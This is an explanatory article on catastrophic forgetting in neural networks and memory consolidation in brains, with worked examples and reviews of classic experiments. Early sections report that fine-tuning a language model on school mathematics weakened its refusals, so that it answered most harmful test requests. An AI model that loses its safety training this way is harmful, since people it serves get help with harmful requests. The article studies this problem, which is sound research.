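# Catastrophic forgetting in networks and memory consolidation in brains

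## What are catastrophic forgetting and memory consolidation?

Catastrophic forgetting, also called catastrophic interference, is the abrupt and severe loss of earlier learning when an artificial neural network learns something new. Memory consolidation is the set of processes that make a new memory durable in the brain. Researchers study the two together because people seldom forget the way simple networks do, and consolidation is a leading explanation for the difference.

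The difference between networks and brains seems to extend beyond memory for facts. Someone who takes a mathematics course learns mathematics and, as far as anyone can tell, keeps the same morals. In a chat model, further training can weaken the refusal of harmful requests. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) taught a language model to refuse such requests, then trained it on school mathematics problems, after which it answered 66 percent of the harmful requests in their tests. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a similar weakening in two newer models. The claim about people rests on everyday observation, and memory may have little to do with why their morals stay the same.

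### Networks, weights and training

An artificial neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and sends an output to the next layer. A weight is the adjustable strength of one connection, and the weights together store what the network has learned. Training means adjusting the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by over 100 experts, the training algorithm does this when the model makes mistakes, so that the model improves.

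The usual way to do this is gradient descent. A loss function L(w) measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples, given its weights w. The gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the algorithm takes a small step the opposite way:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. For a network with a single weight w and the loss (w − 3)², the slope at w = 0 is −6, so with η = 0.1 the first step moves the weight to 0.6. The second moves it to 1.08, and further steps bring it closer to 3, where the loss is zero. The same rule updates the billions of weights in a language model. The loss covers only the examples in current use, so the formula includes older examples only if someone puts them back in.

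Developers train a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialized chips or more. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world but has no consistent way of responding to users. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, usually narrower set of data. They may show the model examples of good answers, or reward outputs that people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Some companies then let customers fine-tune the model again on their own data. Each stage changes the weights left by the earlier stages.

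A conversation does not change a model's weights. When a model picks something up from the text in front of it, only its activations change, which are the temporary values its neurons take while processing that text. According to *The Specification Trap* (2025), such learning lasts only for a single context window, the stretch of text a model can take in at once. If a model discussed algebra with a user all afternoon, its refusals would be no weaker the next morning. It would also remember nothing of the discussion unless the software around it had saved notes.

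School mathematics is a good test case for forgetting because the problems don't teach a model to give harmful answers. If the model still refuses fewer harmful requests after training on them, contrary teaching cannot be the reason. Alssum and colleagues point out that when the training data include harmful examples, the new material conflicts with the old, so forgetting is only part of the problem. The human parallel to that second case would be learning bad behaviour from other people rather than taking a mathematics course.

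### Neurons, synapses and the two kinds of consolidation

Neurons in the brain are cells that signal to other cells through junctions called synapses. Experience can strengthen or weaken a synapse, and most neuroscientists think that memories are stored in patterns of these changes. The synapse is therefore the natural counterpart of the weight, though the likeness is loose. A weight is one number, but *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity* explains that some theoretical models of the synapse contain several internal variables that change at different speeds, so a synapse can be easy to change at one time and hard to change at another.

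Two brain structures, the hippocampus and the neocortex, come up throughout the study of memory. People need the hippocampus, which lies deep in the temporal lobe on each side of the brain, to form new memories of events. The neocortex is the brain's six-layered outer sheet and supports perception, language and reasoning. Patients with damage to the hippocampal region on both sides cannot form new memories but typically keep many old ones. *An Integrated Computational Framework for the Neurobiology of Memory* draws the standard inference that the hippocampus cannot be the final store, because the old memories would then have been lost too. It concludes that something must move or change over time.

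Neuroscientists use the word "consolidation" for two processes that differ in location and speed. Synaptic consolidation stabilizes changed connections between neurons over hours and longer, through molecular and structural changes at individual synapses. In systems consolidation, a memory gradually comes to depend less on the hippocampus and more on the neocortex. Estimates of the timing vary. *Structural, Synaptic, and Epigenetic Dynamics of Enduring Memories* places synaptic consolidation within the first few hours after learning, while *Expertise paradigms for investigating the neural substrates of stable memories* gives a range of seconds to days for synaptic consolidation and months to decades for systems consolidation.

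Suppose someone learns a new colleague's name on Monday. By that night, synaptic consolidation has begun to make the altered synapses harder to disturb, wherever they are in the brain. Systems consolidation concerns which brain regions the person will need for recalling the name a few years later.

The wording "depend less" is cautious because researchers disagree about whether old memories ever become independent of the hippocampus. On the standard theory, they eventually do. On multiple trace theory, the hippocampus keeps supplying a memory's detail for as long as that detail lasts, while the neocortex carries a more general version. Park and Kaang (2026), in *Role of the hippocampus in systems consolidation of remote fear memory*, review evidence, much of it from rodents, that the hippocampus stays involved for weeks or months, which is hard to reconcile with a complete transfer to the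 neocortex. Complementary learning systems theory links consolidation to catastrophic forgetting by proposing that a fast hippocampal learner and a slow neocortical learner together let the brain learn quickly without overwriting what it knows.

### The stability-plasticity dilemma

To learn and remember, a system needs both plasticity, the capacity to change with new experience, and stability, the capacity to keep the effects of old experience. The neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg named the conflict between them the stability-plasticity dilemma in 1980. In *Adaptive resonance theory* (2013), he gives the example that people can learn to recognize a new friend's face without fear of forgetting their family's faces.

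A learner could escape the dilemma by giving every item its own slot, as a lookup table does. Adding a row to the table leaves the others unchanged, but the table has no answer for an item it doesn't contain. Neural networks can handle new cases because they store many items in the same weights and so pick up what the items have in common. This sharing also means that learning new items can damage old ones, so the dilemma is sharpest for learners that generalize.

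Too much stability also does harm. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, place catastrophic forgetting and entrenchment at opposite ends of a continuum. In entrenchment, early learning becomes so fixed that later learning suffers. This may help to explain why adults process words learned early in childhood faster and more accurately than words learned later. Entrenchment can occur in older kinds of network because each neuron squashes its output s into the range from 0 to 1, and the size of a weight change depends on the slope of the squashing curve, s(1 − s). The slope is 0.25 at s = 0.5, but 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, at s = 0.99. A neuron that early training has pushed close to 0 or 1 therefore hardly responds to later errors, even large ones. Adding a small constant to the slope makes the neuron responsive again, so experimenters can vary the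 constant to move a network between the two extremes.

Forgetting is sometimes desirable. Grossberg observes that the settings an infant's brain uses to control its arms would be useless in an adult, and that this kind of learning should replace the old settings. Something similar may be true of values and trained behaviour. People sometimes change their minds about moral questions for good reasons, and developers need to be able to correct a model they trained badly.

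In Grossberg's own theory, the brain solves the dilemma by learning quickly only when incoming signals match its expectations well enough. Neuroscientists have not agreed on this solution. *Domain-specific schema reuse supports flexible learning to learn in the primate brain*, from 2026, still describes the dilemma as unsolved for learning that builds on prior knowledge.

### Values and dispositions

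The comparison so far has used "morals" for the mathematics student and "refusals" for the chat model, which may not be the same kind of thing.

A value, as psychologists use the term, is what a person cares about across situations and over time, as shown in judgment and conduct. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) describes values as strongly tied to feeling, used as standards for judging actions and people, and ordered by priority, so that someone may care about both achievement and kindness but put kindness first. Values also apply across settings. Honesty, an example from the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), can matter at work, in sport, in politics and among friends.

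A disposition is a model's trained tendency to act in a certain way, such as refusing harmful requests. Using the word doesn't imply any view about what, if anything, lies behind the behaviour. Opinions on that differ widely. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *Do LLMs Have Values?* that language models do have values, meaning a latent, stable structure of preferences that shows in a model's judgments across contexts. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an AI system has "acquired preferences" but no values of its own because, unlike an organism, it does not produce and maintain its own components. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that, for some philosophers, to desire something is simply to have a suitable set of dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. On this view, a model with enough dispositions of the right sort would have desires, and perhaps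 something close to values.

Whichever side is right, one practical reason to keep the words apart is that comparisons between models and people can mix narrow habits with broad values. Refusing a certain class of requests is a narrow habit, and its loss may be weak evidence about the rest of a model's conduct, just as a person can stop being polite and remain kind. A fair comparison would match refusals with narrow human habits, or broad tendencies in models with human values.

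The other reason is that a definition can settle the question in advance. Zhang and colleagues define values as stable, so by their definition anything a model loses in an afternoon of fine-tuning was never a value, and "model values last" is true whatever happens to models. The same problem arises with people. In ordinary speech, a passion that someone drops after a week hardly counts as a value, so values seem to last. Only measurements of the same people at different times can show how stable their values are.

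### The argument from memory to lasting dispositions

With these terms in place, the contrast between the student and the chat model suggests an argument:

1. Networks that train on one task after another overwrite what they learned first.
2. Brains have mechanisms that prevent such overwriting.
3. Human values last because of those mechanisms.
4. Language models lose their dispositions because they lack those mechanisms.
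5. Therefore, adding such mechanisms to a model's training would make its dispositions last.

Alssum and colleagues accept a version of the last two steps. They attribute the loss of refusals to catastrophic forgetting and apply remedies from research on that problem. The earlier steps involve the comparison with people, and each needs its own evidence.

Premise 1 depends on why, and under what conditions, a network loses its first task when it trains on a second. The classic evidence comes from small networks and may not apply to large ones. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen argues that size and pretraining both reduce interference. Developers train language models in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage erased the one before. The word "overwrite" is also open to challenge, because a network may perform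 badly on an old task while its weights still hold most of what the task requires. Whether the old learning is erased or only hidden matters for premises 1 and 4.

Premise 2 covers why the brain would need two learning systems, what hippocampal replay (the reactivation of earlier activity patterns during sleep or rest) does for memory, and how synapses protect old learning. It also matters whether brains ever forget catastrophically. If they do when the protection fails, that would be good evidence that the protection normally prevents such forgetting.

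Premise 3 is the largest leap, because most research on consolidation deals with memory for events, places, fears and skills, and caring about honesty is none of these. Daily life could also explain why human values last. The mathematics student goes home each evening to family and friends who still expect decency, and so practises old values throughout the course. This is interleaved learning, in which new material is mixed with continued exposure to the old. The chat model trains only on mathematics until its run ends. Any test of whether replay and consolidation explain why human values last has to separate the effects of the brain from those of the surroundings.

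Premise 4 contains claims about what happens to a language model's dispositions when training continues, and why. Researchers can measure what happens, and the answer could well differ between refusals and broader tendencies. The cause is harder to establish. A disposition might be fragile because safety training was brief or shallow, in which case a lack of consolidation would be at most part of the cause.

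Experiments can test step 5 directly. Engineers have two families of methods that resemble what brains are thought to do. Experience replay mixes stored or regenerated examples of old tasks into the new training, and regularization adds a penalty that keeps weights or outputs close to their earlier state. Researchers can measure whether these methods preserve a language model's dispositions and how much over-refusal (the refusal of harmless requests that look harmful) they cause. The results don't depend on premise 3, because the methods could work on models even if human values last for other reasons. Success wouldn't prove premise 4 either, because a remedy can work even if its absence didn't cause the problem, as when aspirin relieves a headache. Even if every remedy works, it will remain an open question how much of the difference between human values and model dispositions memory explains.

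## Why does a network lose its first task when it is trained on a second?

According to premise 1 of the argument from memory, networks overwrite what they learned first. A short calculation for a unit with two weights shows how this happens.

### A network with two weights

The unit takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A the input is (1, 1) and the correct output is 1. In task B the input is (1, 0) and the correct output is 0. The loss on each task is half the squared error, so the loss on A is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)².

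Training on A starts with both weights at zero. Since both inputs are 1, gradient descent raises the weights equally, and they converge to (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 1. Training then switches to B. The output for (1, 0) is 0.5 when it should be 0, so w₁ has to fall. The second input is 0, so the gradient for w₂ is zero and w₂ doesn't change. Training on B ends at (0, 0.5), where the loss on B is zero but the output on A has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

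The unit could have performed both tasks, because the weights (0, 1) give the right answer to each. Training on B alone never reaches those weights, because the error on B does not depend on w₂, so w₂ does not rise to compensate when w₁ falls. Interleaved learning does raise w₂. Whenever a step on B lowers w₁, the output on A drops below 1, and the next step on A raises both weights. The next step on B lowers w₁ again but leaves the increase in w₂ in place. Both errors are zero only at (0, 1), so with small steps the weights settle there.

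Alternating between the tasks eventually solves both, even if the unit trains on each task until it has solved it before switching. After the first loss, the weights are (0, 0.5). Retraining on A moves them to (0.25, 0.75), and retraining on B moves them to (0, 0.75). The next round moves them to (0.125, 0.875) and then to (0, 0.875). The output on A at the end of each round of B is 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, so the error on A halves each time and stays large only if training never returns to A.

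### Steep and flat directions

The same reasoning applies to networks of any size. When training on A has finished, A's loss is at the bottom of a valley and its slope is zero. A small change in the weights, Δw, then raises the loss on A by about

½ Δwᵀ H Δw

Here H is the curvature of A's loss, a table of numbers showing how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. In the example every entry of H is 1 and Δw is (−0.5, 0), so the formula gives ½ × 0.25 × 1 = 0.125. Calculating the loss directly gives the same result, since an output of 0.5 instead of 1 has a squared error of 0.25, and the loss is half of that. The match is exact because this loss is quadratic. In a large network the formula is an approximation that gets worse as the weights move further.

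According to the formula, the direction of a change matters as well as its size. A's output changes quickly if both weights rise or fall together, but it stays the same if one rises and the other falls by the same amount, because their sum is unchanged. The change that B produced is an equal mixture of the two, (−0.25, −0.25) plus (−0.25, +0.25), and only the first part harmed A. A longer step of (−0.5, +0.5) would have taken the weights to (0, 1) without harming A. So forgetting depends on how much of the new task's update lies along the steep directions of the old task's loss. Several remedies keep new learning out of those directions. One is elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most to the old task.

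### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

Researchers had always expected some interference of this kind, but its severity became clear only when psychologists tried to use networks as models of human memory. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on 17 "ones" facts, the single-digit sums that include a 1. The network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units (between input and output) and 24 output units. Once it got all the ones right, they trained it on 17 "twos" facts and tested it on the ones along the way. Accuracy on the ones fell from 100 percent to 57 percent after one pass through the twos, 30 percent after two, 20 percent by the fifth, 1 percent by the tenth and zero by the fifteenth.

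Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, replicated the result. They built the same network and ran the experiment five times, with 16 problems in each set. The average number of ones problems it got right fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos problems, and to 2.8 after five passes.

To compare the network with people, McCloskey and Cohen also simulated a memory experiment for which human data existed. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood had asked people to learn pairs made of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" with "regal", and then a second list that paired the same syllables with different adjectives. Psychologists call this an AB-AC design because the A items stay the same and their partners change. People forgot the first list gradually, and could still recall more than half of it once they had stopped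 improving on the second. The network lost practically the whole first list before it got anything right on the second, even though its input included a signal for which list was being used. McCloskey and Cohen tried varying the number of hidden units, the learning rate and the amount of practice on the first list, and freezing some of the weights, but none of these changes reduced the forgetting enough.

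Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks that had to recognize items they had studied, even when they had learned those items well. As learning went on, the networks also often became worse at telling studied items from new ones, whereas people usually become better. Ratcliff tried several modified networks, including one with prelearned memory, but none of them solved the two problems.

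Hetherington and Seidenberg objected that the training in these experiments was too rigid for a fair comparison with people, since children don't stop practising one block of sums when they start another. They also found savings, meaning faster relearning of something that appeared to be forgotten, so the network had kept some trace of the ones sums. Their objection to rigid training is fair for arithmetic but weaker for the word lists, because Barnes and Underwood also taught their lists one after the other, and people still remembered more than half of the first. But those people already had a lifetime of experience with language, while the network started with random weights, and this difference turned out to matter a good deal.

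### Overlap and its uses

The psychologist Robert French proposed a cause that covers all these results. In *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (1991), he argued that interference comes from overlap between representations, the patterns of activity that different inputs produce in the hidden units. He measured the overlap of two patterns by taking the smaller of the two activities at each unit and averaging these over all the units. For the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the overlap is (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3. Overlap causes interference because the change in a weight is proportional to the activity that passes through it, so the outgoing weights of units that are inactive in the new pattern don't change. In the two-weight example, tasks A and B share only the first input, and training on B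 changed only w₁.

The same overlap lets a network generalize. After training on A but before training on B, the unit gave an output of 0.5 for (1, 0), an input it had never received. This was wrong because the right answer was 0, but if the right answer had been 1, the unit would have started halfway there. If A's input were (1, 0) and B's were (0, 1), the tasks would share no weights, and training on one could neither harm nor help the other.

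French tried a sparser code, in which fewer hidden units carry each item. The method, activation sharpening, slightly raises the activity of the most active hidden units during training and damps the rest. French trained a network with eight hidden units on eleven associations, then on a twelfth, and counted how many cycles of retraining it took to restore one of the original eleven. The ordinary network needed 330 cycles on average. Sharpening one unit reduced this to 81, and sharpening two reduced it to 53. With three units sharpened it took 175 cycles, and with four it took 326, about as many as with no sharpening.

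Two may have been the best number of active units because one would give too few patterns. With only one of eight units active at a time, there are eight possible patterns for eleven items. With two active, there are 28. French suggested choosing the smallest number of active units that gives enough patterns for all the items, which is two for this network.

The counting also shows that a network with sparse coding runs out of distinct patterns sooner. French expected it to generalize less well too, since less of the network takes part in each response. *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, French's summary of a 1993 workshop, reports that sharpening did fail on large sets of items, for lack of patterns. But the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky had found that sharpening did not harm generalization. Generalization did suffer in another group of models, which avoid overlap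 by making each hidden unit respond to a narrower range of inputs. So a network can do without some overlap, but with none it would be close to a lookup table.

### Why deep networks forget more than chance would predict

It is easy to understand why two arithmetic tasks overlap, but harder to see why training on one subject should damage a network's performance on a quite different one. A modern network has millions of weights or more, and the old task's loss is steep in only a few of the possible directions in which those weights can change. A change in an arbitrary direction should therefore have little effect on that loss.

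Training on a second task changes a network partly along the directions in which its error on the first task rises most steeply. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, measured the direction of new-task updates in several kinds of image network. Nearly 10 percent of the update lay along the steepest 0.06 percent of directions, which made forgetting about a thousand times worse than a random change of the same size would have. This alignment appeared even when the old task was to classify pictures and the new one was to judge whether a sentence expressed a positive or negative opinion.

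Forgetting is so severe in deep networks because of their layers. Training on the first task tends to leave each layer's weights low-rank, so the layer passes on signals in a few directions and almost blocks the rest. To compute the update for one layer, the training algorithm sends signals forward through the layers before it and errors backward through the layers after it. Both passes push the new task's update into the few directions that the first task left open, which are the ones the first task depends on. This effect requires at least two layers and grows with depth. The two-weight unit shows how forgetting arises but not this effect, because it has only one layer. By Peng and colleagues' measure, its alignment is exactly 1, the value for a random change.

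The mathematical argument covers a simplified case, the first step of new training in networks whose units only add and multiply. Peng and colleagues strengthened the evidence that alignment causes forgetting by reducing the alignment and measuring the effect. When they used an existing method to remove the part due to the forward signals, accuracy on earlier tasks still fell by an average of 8.4 percentage points over a sequence of ten image tasks. When they also removed the part due to the backward errors, the drop was 1.4 points, though accuracy on each task just after training was slightly lower, at 87.9 percent against 89.6. The networks were far smaller than today's language models, so the thousandfold figure may not hold for those models.

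### What size and pretraining change

*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) states that deep networks almost completely lack the human ability to learn continually. Andrew Lampinen takes a different view in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, arguing that the field drew its conclusions from small networks, sometimes only a few layers deep, trained on many tasks in turn. In *Effect of scale on catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Dyer and Lewkowycz (2022) found that large pretrained image and language models were much more resistant to forgetting than models that started from random weights, and that this resistance grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data.

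Phil Hetherington had already reported the benefit of pretraining at the 1993 workshop. He found that interference almost disappeared if the network first learned a large body of items of the same type as those in the test. The earlier learning led the network to represent new items with less overlap. This seems to contradict Ratcliff's finding that a network with prelearned memory forgot like the others. The most likely explanation is that earlier learning helps when old and new material share regularities, which are common in English spelling but almost absent from arbitrary pairs of items.

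McCloskey and Cohen had added hidden units without much success, and enlarging the two-weight example shows why. If task A has ten inputs, all set to 1, training from zero leaves every weight at 0.1. If task B uses only one of those inputs, and its correct output is again 0, training on B sets one weight to zero and A's output falls to 0.9. If B uses five of the ten, all five weights go to zero and A's output falls to 0.5, as it did in the small unit. More weights help only if the tasks share a smaller proportion of them. According to Lampinen, this is part of what happens in wider networks, where gradients are sparser and those of different tasks point in less related directions.

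*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a second mechanism. In its simplified model, a network with N hidden units ends up keeping the N features with the highest utility. A feature's utility is its strength multiplied by how often its task occurs. Suppose a common task makes up 99 percent of the data and has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, while a rare task makes up 1 percent and has one feature of strength 1. The rare feature has a utility of 0.01, while the ninth feature of the common task has a utility of 0.0122 and the tenth 0.0099. A network with nine units therefore uses all of them for the common task and soon loses any progress on the rare one. A network with ten units also keeps the rare feature.

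A larger network also has less left to learn about the common tasks, so training on them disturbs it less. Huang and colleagues prove that the gradient from the common tasks is at most 2√(λδ), where λ is the utility of their strongest feature and δ is the part of those tasks that the network does not yet capture. If δ shrinks a hundredfold, this limit shrinks tenfold.

In one experiment, researchers withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time. Narrow networks learned a little of it at each exposure and lost it before the next, while wide networks retained what they had learned and built on it. The researchers found the same pattern in language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights, trained on ordinary text with some invented tasks mixed in. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks, and their gradients for different tasks interfered less.

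These results explain how a large model can retain a task that appears only occasionally in its training. They are weaker evidence about what happens when the old task never returns, because the rare task came back in every experiment. The second mechanism may also give less protection at the start of a new training stage. The upper limit on disturbance is low when the network has already learned the data that dominate its training, and those data may be new to it when the stage begins.

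### Why training in stages works

Training in stages works for language models, so they must forget far less from one stage to the next than McCloskey and Cohen's network forgot of its sums. According to Lampinen, some common practices probably help, in addition to size and pretraining. Developers often add an intermediate stage, called mid-training, that makes the change of data less abrupt. During reinforcement learning, they often use regularization to keep the model's outputs close to the starting model's. They may also update only a small subset of the weights.

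The two-weight example suggests a further reason. If B's correct output had been 0.5, the error would have been zero and training on B would have changed nothing. A pretrained model is in a similar position when fine-tuning begins. Because a good answer is in ordinary language, the model already predicts most of its words, so many of the errors are small and cause only small updates. The new examples also still use grammar, vocabulary and common knowledge, so much of what the model learned in pretraining is in effect interleaved with the new material, without anyone planning it.

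That kind of protection covers only the abilities that the new training exercises. School mathematics problems give a model constant practice in reading English and following an argument, but none in refusing harmful requests. Training on them could therefore leave its general abilities intact and its refusals much weaker, and the success of training in stages is no evidence against this. Developers would notice damaged grammar at once, but they would discover the loss of a rarely used habit only by testing for it.

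## Why would a brain need two learning systems?

Complementary learning systems theory is the best-known account of how brains avoid the catastrophic forgetting that occurs in networks, so premise 2 of the argument from memory relies heavily on it. The theory began with a puzzle about amnesia. If people's lasting knowledge is in the neocortex, why do they need a hippocampus to acquire it?

### What amnesia takes and what it spares

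Surgeons treated a patient known as H.M. for severe epilepsy by removing large parts of the hippocampus and the surrounding tissue from both sides of his brain. Afterwards he could hardly form new memories of events, and he had lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation. But his intelligence was intact, and he seemed to remember his more distant past.

*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) starts from H.M. and later patients with similar damage. These patients have great trouble learning arbitrary pairs of words, but over several sessions they can learn to read mirror-reversed print. They also pick up the pattern common to a set of examples as well as anyone. So some part of the brain can learn gradually without the hippocampus.

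Among memories formed before the damage, patients lose recent ones and keep remote ones, with a gradient between them that covers 15 years or more in severe cases. This gradient alone doesn't prove that memories move or change over time. The brain might make two copies of every memory at the start, a hippocampal copy that fades quickly and a neocortical copy that fades slowly. Losing the hippocampus would then matter less for old memories, because their hippocampal copies would already have faded.

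Three experiments on rats and monkeys contradict that explanation. Animals without a hippocampus remembered older events better than recent ones, which should never happen if their neocortical copies only fade. In both rat experiments, animals that lost the hippocampus within a day of an experience performed at chance when tested on it, while those that kept it longer did much better. McClelland and colleagues concluded that the neocortical memory must grow stronger while the hippocampus is still working.

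This evidence is less secure than it looked in 1995. One of the rat experiments was Kim and Fanselow's study of fear. *Life, the Hippocampus, and Everything*, a neuroscientist's first-person account of work on rats, describes repeated failed attempts to find a similar gradient. It concludes that if a type of memory depends on the hippocampus at first, it always will. Kim and Fanselow had given each rat 15 shocks, more than the other laboratory's animal care committee would allow in one session, and this may or may not explain the disagreement.

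Brain imaging in healthy adults fits the theory better. In *Direct neural evidence for the contrastive roles of the complementary learning systems*, adults learned unfamiliar words in their own language and later named the items during a brain scan. Both the hippocampus and the regions that support established vocabulary were active. Faster naming correlated with more activity in the language regions and less in the memory regions, as the theory predicts for more consolidated words. Hippocampal activity during naming also predicted more than half of the variation in how well people retained the words six months later. These correlations can't establish that the hippocampus trained the language regions.

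### The penguin simulation

McClelland and colleagues developed an idea that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1971. They assume that the neocortex keeps its knowledge in the same connections that do its everyday processing, as a network does in its weights, and that each experience changes those connections slightly. The hippocampus makes large changes to its own connections at once, storing a compressed sketch of the activity across the neocortex. Later, when something reminds the person of the event, or during rest or sleep, the hippocampus can reinstate the original pattern in the neocortex. Each reinstatement changes the neocortex a little more, until it can produce the pattern without the hippocampus.

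Suppose someone at their grandfather's 70th birthday party watched Neil Armstrong step onto the moon. At first, the hippocampus stores Armstrong's words and the party as one memory. If the person later recalls the words in many settings without recalling the party, the neocortex will gradually form a memory of the words alone, as a fact separate from the event.

To explain why the neocortex doesn't store new memories immediately, McClelland and colleagues used a network that the psychologist David Rumelhart had designed to learn facts about living things. Its input is a name and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", and its output is the correct completions, here "grow", "move" and "fly". They trained it on eight plants and animals, mixing all the facts and making small weight changes. After 25 passes through the facts, the network's internal patterns for the eight still had no sensible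 grouping. After 200 passes, the patterns separated plants from animals, and after 500 they also separated trees from flowers and birds from fish.

These groupings let the network generalize. If it then learns that a sparrow is a bird while still training on the old facts, it forms a pattern for the sparrow like those for the robin and the canary. It can then produce correct answers about what a sparrow has and can do, without having been trained on those facts.

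McClelland and colleagues next taught the network about the penguin, a bird that can swim but cannot fly. In focused training, they presented only the penguin, over and over. In interleaved training, they added the penguin to the full set of facts and continued as before. The learning rate was the same in both.

With focused training, the network learned about the penguin much faster, but it came to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as things that swim and don't fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, since a penguin can do everything a fish can, but its answers about birds became much worse. With interleaved training, the network took far longer to learn about the penguin, but there was hardly any interference because it kept seeing the old facts.

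McClelland and colleagues drew three principles from these simulations and the experiments of McCloskey and Cohen:

1. A network discovers the structure of a subject through gradual, interleaved learning.
2. Rapid learning of new material causes catastrophic interference in a network that already knows part of the subject.
3. A network can add new material without interference if it learns the material gradually, mixed with continued exposure to what it already knows.

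If the neocortex learns like this network, that would explain the puzzle about amnesia. The brain needs somewhere to store a new memory immediately without damaging what it already knows, and the hippocampus provides that. Consolidation is slow because the neocortex has to mix the new memory with the old ones.

This reasoning explains why two systems would be useful, but it doesn't prove that the brain has them for that reason. It also leaves open where the old material comes from. McClelland and colleagues quote an earlier description of the consolidation period as full of external events, such as repetition, as well as internal rehearsal. So even in the original theory, a person's surroundings may provide some of the interleaving, which matters for any claim that the brain alone keeps human values stable.

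### Why the neocortex has to learn slowly

The argument depends on slow learning in the neocortex, and McClelland and colleagues give two reasons for it. To explain the first, they use a simple learning rule:

change in weight = rate × (current evidence − weight)

In their example, the evidence is the product of the activities of two connected units, so the weight tracks how strongly the units tend to be active together. The same rule can estimate any average. For example, the weight could estimate how likely a bird is to fly, with each bird counting as 1 if it flies and 0 if it doesn't. At a learning rate of 1, the estimate depends only on the latest bird, so a single penguin takes it to 0. At lower rates, it is a running average over many birds. If 90 percent of birds fly, the estimate stays near 0.9, typically straying by about 0.07 at a rate of 0.1 and by about 0.02 at a rate of 0.01.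 Slower learning gives a more accurate estimate because it draws on a larger sample.

The rate also determines how long old experience counts. Each new experience multiplies the influence of the old estimate by (1 − rate). After 50 experiences, an old estimate keeps 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent, of its influence at a rate of 0.01, but only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent, at a rate of 0.1. Fifty penguins in a row would lower an estimate of 0.9 to about 0.54 at the slower rate and almost to zero at the faster one.

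A low learning rate only delays forgetting, however. Even at a rate of 0.01, the old estimate retains less than 1 percent of its influence after 500 penguins. A slow learner keeps its old knowledge only if it sees flying birds again soon enough, so the theory requires interleaving as well as a low rate.

The other reason is that, in a network with several layers, the best change to one weight depends on the other weights. Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights, a × b, with both at 1 and a correct output of 2. Raising either weight alone to 2 would give the correct output. With the squared-error loss from the earlier examples, gradient descent at a rate of 1 raises both to 2, and the output jumps to 4, further from the target. At a rate of 0.1, both weights rise to 1.1 and the output rises to 1.21, closer to the target. Small steps let the algorithm recalculate the change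 to each weight before changes to the others make it wrong.

### What the hippocampus adds

Slow learning is a poor way to deal with danger. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) gives the example of meeting a lion at a watering hole. At a learning rate of 0.01, a person would need 69 such meetings to move their estimate of the danger halfway to its proper value, and few people would survive that many. A single large change to the neocortex would avoid the delay, but it could damage what the person knows about other, less threatening animals.

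The hippocampus can learn from a single experience because it gives each experience a distinct pattern of activity, a process called pattern separation. A simple example has five input units, A to E, and ten further units that each respond to one pair of inputs. An experience that activates A, B and C turns on the units for AB, AC and BC. A similar experience that activates B, C and D turns on BC, BD and CD. The two experiences share two of their three inputs but only one of their three pairs. Units that respond to larger combinations would reduce the overlap further.

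French tried this remedy in artificial networks, where codes with fewer active units interfered less. The dentate gyrus, an input region of the hippocampus, has one of the sparsest codes in the brain. Roughly 0.5 to 1 percent of its neurons respond to a given situation, compared with about 10 percent in high-level visual areas of the neocortex. If two random patterns each activate 1 percent of neurons, then on average 1 percent of the neurons active in one are also active in the other. Memories in the dentate gyrus should therefore overlap about a tenth as much as in those visual areas, or less. Stronger connections among the active neurons then allow part of a pattern to bring back the whole, so the sight of the watering hole is enough to recall the lion.

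A brain with only a hippocampus would also do badly. According to Kumaran and colleagues, the hippocampus has limited capacity, and a code that keeps similar experiences separate discards what they have in common. The hippocampus would record a lion at one watering hole and a lion at another, but it would not readily extract the general lesson about lions and water.

### Rats that learned too quickly

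In 2007 Tse and colleagues reported that rats can take new information into the neocortex within two days. McClelland acknowledged in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems* (2013) that this finding challenged the theory as he and his colleagues had presented it.

The rats learned to associate six flavours with six places in an arena 1.6 metres square. On each trial, a rat tasted a flavour in a start box and then searched for more of the same food, always buried in sand or sawdust at that flavour's place. The rats improved gradually over 16 sessions. Then, in a single session, the researchers replaced two of the pairs with new flavours at nearby places. The next day the rats searched in the right places for the new flavours.

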